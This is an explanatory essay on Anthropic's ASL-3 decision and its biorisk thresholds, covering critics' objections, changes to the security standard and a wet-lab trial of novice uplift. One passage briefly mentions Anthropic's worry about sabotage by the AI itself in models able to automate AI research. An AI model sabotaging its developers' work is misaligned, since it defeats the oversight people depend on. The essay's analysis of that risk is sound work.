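Anthropic's statements about whether its models have reached the lower threshold are not quite consistent. In a passage of the roadmap dated 22 February 2026, Anthropic said its most powerful models could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. In its summaries of Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed the threshold, though it treats them as if they do. The later wording deserves more weight because it comes from assessments of particular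 models, while the roadmap is a planning document.

By October 2026 Anthropic was applying this treatment even to a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which it released with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. A year earlier, it had cleared Haiku 4.5 for ASL-2. For some of its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, it also restricted biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. It restricted this research for Opus 5.5 even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the higher threshold.

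## How did outsiders judge the report and the ASL-3 decision?

The March report drew little discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety debate new work. A bot reposted Anthropic's text there, and commenters discussed only how the bot should label copied material.

The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had given the same warning in February, got a closer reading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called its safety work "world-class" in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025). Mowshowitz thought the model was safe for now but close to "the danger zone". The uplift in the planning trial was only slightly under Anthropic's limit, and scores on tests like this tend to rise fast. Mowshowitz also worried that the participants had less supporting software than would soon be available.

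Some people Mowshowitz quotes thought the warning applied to more than one company. Dean Ball, a policy writer, thought OpenAI's system card for its o3-mini model "basically said the same thing". Luca Righetti, a researcher who later helped lead a large laboratory trial on these risks, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both saw a significant chance that their next models would reach a chemical or biological risk threshold.

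### The reaction in May 2025

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, brought the warning to a general audience in an interview with TIME when Claude Opus 4 launched. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Kaplan as saying that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Kaplan also said that Anthropic did not know for sure that the model was risky, but that it was too close to rule the risk out.

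Kaplan's second statement is closer to the published results. In Anthropic's own planning trial, everyone who had Opus 4's help still made critical errors.

On launch day, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely attacked Anthropic's record in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), but he also wrote that the company seemed to be keeping most of its commitments and had added substantial safeguards without knowing that it needed them. One reader replied that every other company was far worse, because none of them admitted the risks or took reasonable precautions. That was too harsh on OpenAI, at least about admitting the risks, since in June Fortune (2025) covered OpenAI's warning that its future models would carry a higher risk of helping people create biological weapons.

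### The promise to define ASL-4

Lovely's main complaint was that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the first RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Describing the next level of danger in advance makes it harder for a company to explain the danger away when a model reaches that level. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, but Lovely said the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

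An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Since then, an ASL has meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. After Lovely published the article, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is approaching a threshold, and that the current policy lacked them.

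Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped the commitment. In the May 2025 policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "not to maintain" a commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The entry is dated 31 March 2025, months after the revision that the spokesperson cited and 12 days after Anthropic reported that Claude was getting closer to needing ASL-3. In its web summary of policy changes, Anthropic mentions the new commitment but not the old one.

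The practical loss was smaller than Lovely's headline suggests. The March revision also added the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, so Anthropic had a written standard to compare Opus 4 with when it ruled out ASL-4. But it had not publicly described the tests it would use or the safeguards that would follow. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and the levels above it "largely undefined".

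Another reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had never determined that Opus 4 passed the ASL-3 threshold. This defence is weak because the RSP required the company to treat a model as having passed the threshold if it could not rule that out.

### The narrower security standard

Critics objected more strongly to Anthropic changing its security standard eight days before the launch. They argued that a company should not weaken a standard at the last minute to meet it. In the comments on the article, Lovely agreed that this was "a more significant walkback" than the one over ASL-4.

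The ASL-3 standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders. In the amended footnote, Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic does not give their number there. If most technical staff can request access, the exception is large. It could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal gangs, which the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account.

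Anthropic called the change a minor revision and defended it in the changelog. The CBRN threshold is about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. The same security standard applies to models that could automate junior AI research, but with those models Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

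The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable for a single theft by someone who wants a weapon. It is less convincing if someone steals a model for its commercial value and then sells or publishes it, because that would also give many people a model without safeguards.

The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy. The RSP required ASL-3 security, or an equally strong stopgap, once the company concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections for Opus 4. If Anthropic reached that conclusion before the policy changed on 14 May, and its controls met only the narrower standard, it would have been in breach until the change. But it may have used a permitted stopgap, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and outsiders did not have enough information to tell whether a breach occurred.

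A later forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, raised a similar problem about the cloud companies that host Claude. Its author takes "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, so the exception would not cover Amazon or Google staff with access to the relevant machines, and Anthropic would still have to protect the weights from them. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was well protected against everyone the standard covers, including partners' staff with access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights.

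### A company judging itself

Outsiders could not settle these disputes because the RSP was voluntary. As Perrigo pointed out, Anthropic decided for itself whether it was complying, and the only penalty for breaking the policy was damage to its reputation.

The company's spokesperson rejected Lovely's suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Lovely replied that the Trust was supposed to have appointed three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but that Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in total. Even a working board would have been an internal check, and an earlier forum post about the October 2024 version of the policy had suggested strong outside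 auditing. The post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, complained that decisions about safety levels depended on little more than the judgment of two officials.

Anthropic defends self-regulation by arguing that it has a commercial reason to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), since it cannot release a model until the safeguards are ready and may lose customers if they are late. It also hopes to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Anthropic later noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring developers to publish such frameworks. But a company that must publish its rules can still decide what they require. The 2026 version of the RSP calls for outside reviewers in some circumstances, though Anthropic said when it introduced the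 requirement that its current models did not trigger it.

### Reviews of the biology tests

Three weeks after the launch, Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), which compared eight developers. It concluded that company tests did not provide strong evidence that AI helps amateurs make biological weapons. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out.

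One of outside critics' two main objections to the evidence was that high scores on the published exams were weak evidence of the danger, because an exam leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. They gave more weight to the Virology Capabilities Test than to the other public exams because its questions cover practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online.

The other objection was that Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme for its planning trial or explain where its uplift limits came from. Without those details, Ho and Berg could not tell whether a model could even reach the fivefold limit. Some of this secrecy keeps dangerous information from spreading, but they doubted that this could explain all of it. They also noted that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result creates extra work.

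People could criticise Anthropic's evidence in detail largely because the company had published more of it than other companies had. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found no published information on any from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A July 2025 comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although Meta had run one for its older Llama 3 model, according to Ho and Berg.

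The most basic doubt was about hands-on skill. Sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, and on equipment that is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Writing a plan tests little of this. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill, but they also thought only physical trials could properly answer them.

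### Anthropic's defence and its first laboratory trial

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) responds to sceptics. It describes biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk and acknowledges that people inside the company disagree about how large the risk is. It argues for concentrating on biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard kits have removed some of the practical obstacles. It adds that a good enough model might help a novice who gets stuck halfway through a procedure, which a website cannot do.

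Anthropic also disclosed a small laboratory trial from 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many believe.

That reading of the weak result is fair. If people already succeed without Claude, the model has little room to help, so the pilot could not provide much evidence for or against uplift. Success at basic procedures also does not show that novices could manage difficult ones. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

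### The larger laboratory trial

In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the results of a trial with the same two backers. It is very probably the trial Anthropic meant. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4, with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that represent skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and supplied the laboratory and materials, but did not teach the methods. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

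The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives the results for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
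| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed.

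So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also did not fully match Anthropic's threshold. It was too easy in that participants did not have to find their own equipment and materials, as real attackers would. But they had 156 hours, while the threshold allows up to a year of work.

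The trial's result counts against the idea that mid-2025 models made novices far more capable in the laboratory. Opus 4 had raised scores on written plans by a factor of about 2.5, and the laboratory estimate was much lower, though the two ratios measure different things. The trial does not show that the ASL-3 decision was a mistake. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out significant help, and the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit either.

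The trial is also a reason to be cautious about expert opinion, which had been part of the case for ASL-3. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking by accuracy is uncertain.

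Learning the results only slightly changed their view of the danger. Among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half did not change their estimate. They expected newer models to help more, but thought the improvement would be slow, forecasting that 11% of novices using AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2030.

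Anthropic itself called the laboratory evidence "ambiguous" in February 2026, especially because such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but conceded that its uncertainty made its case weak.
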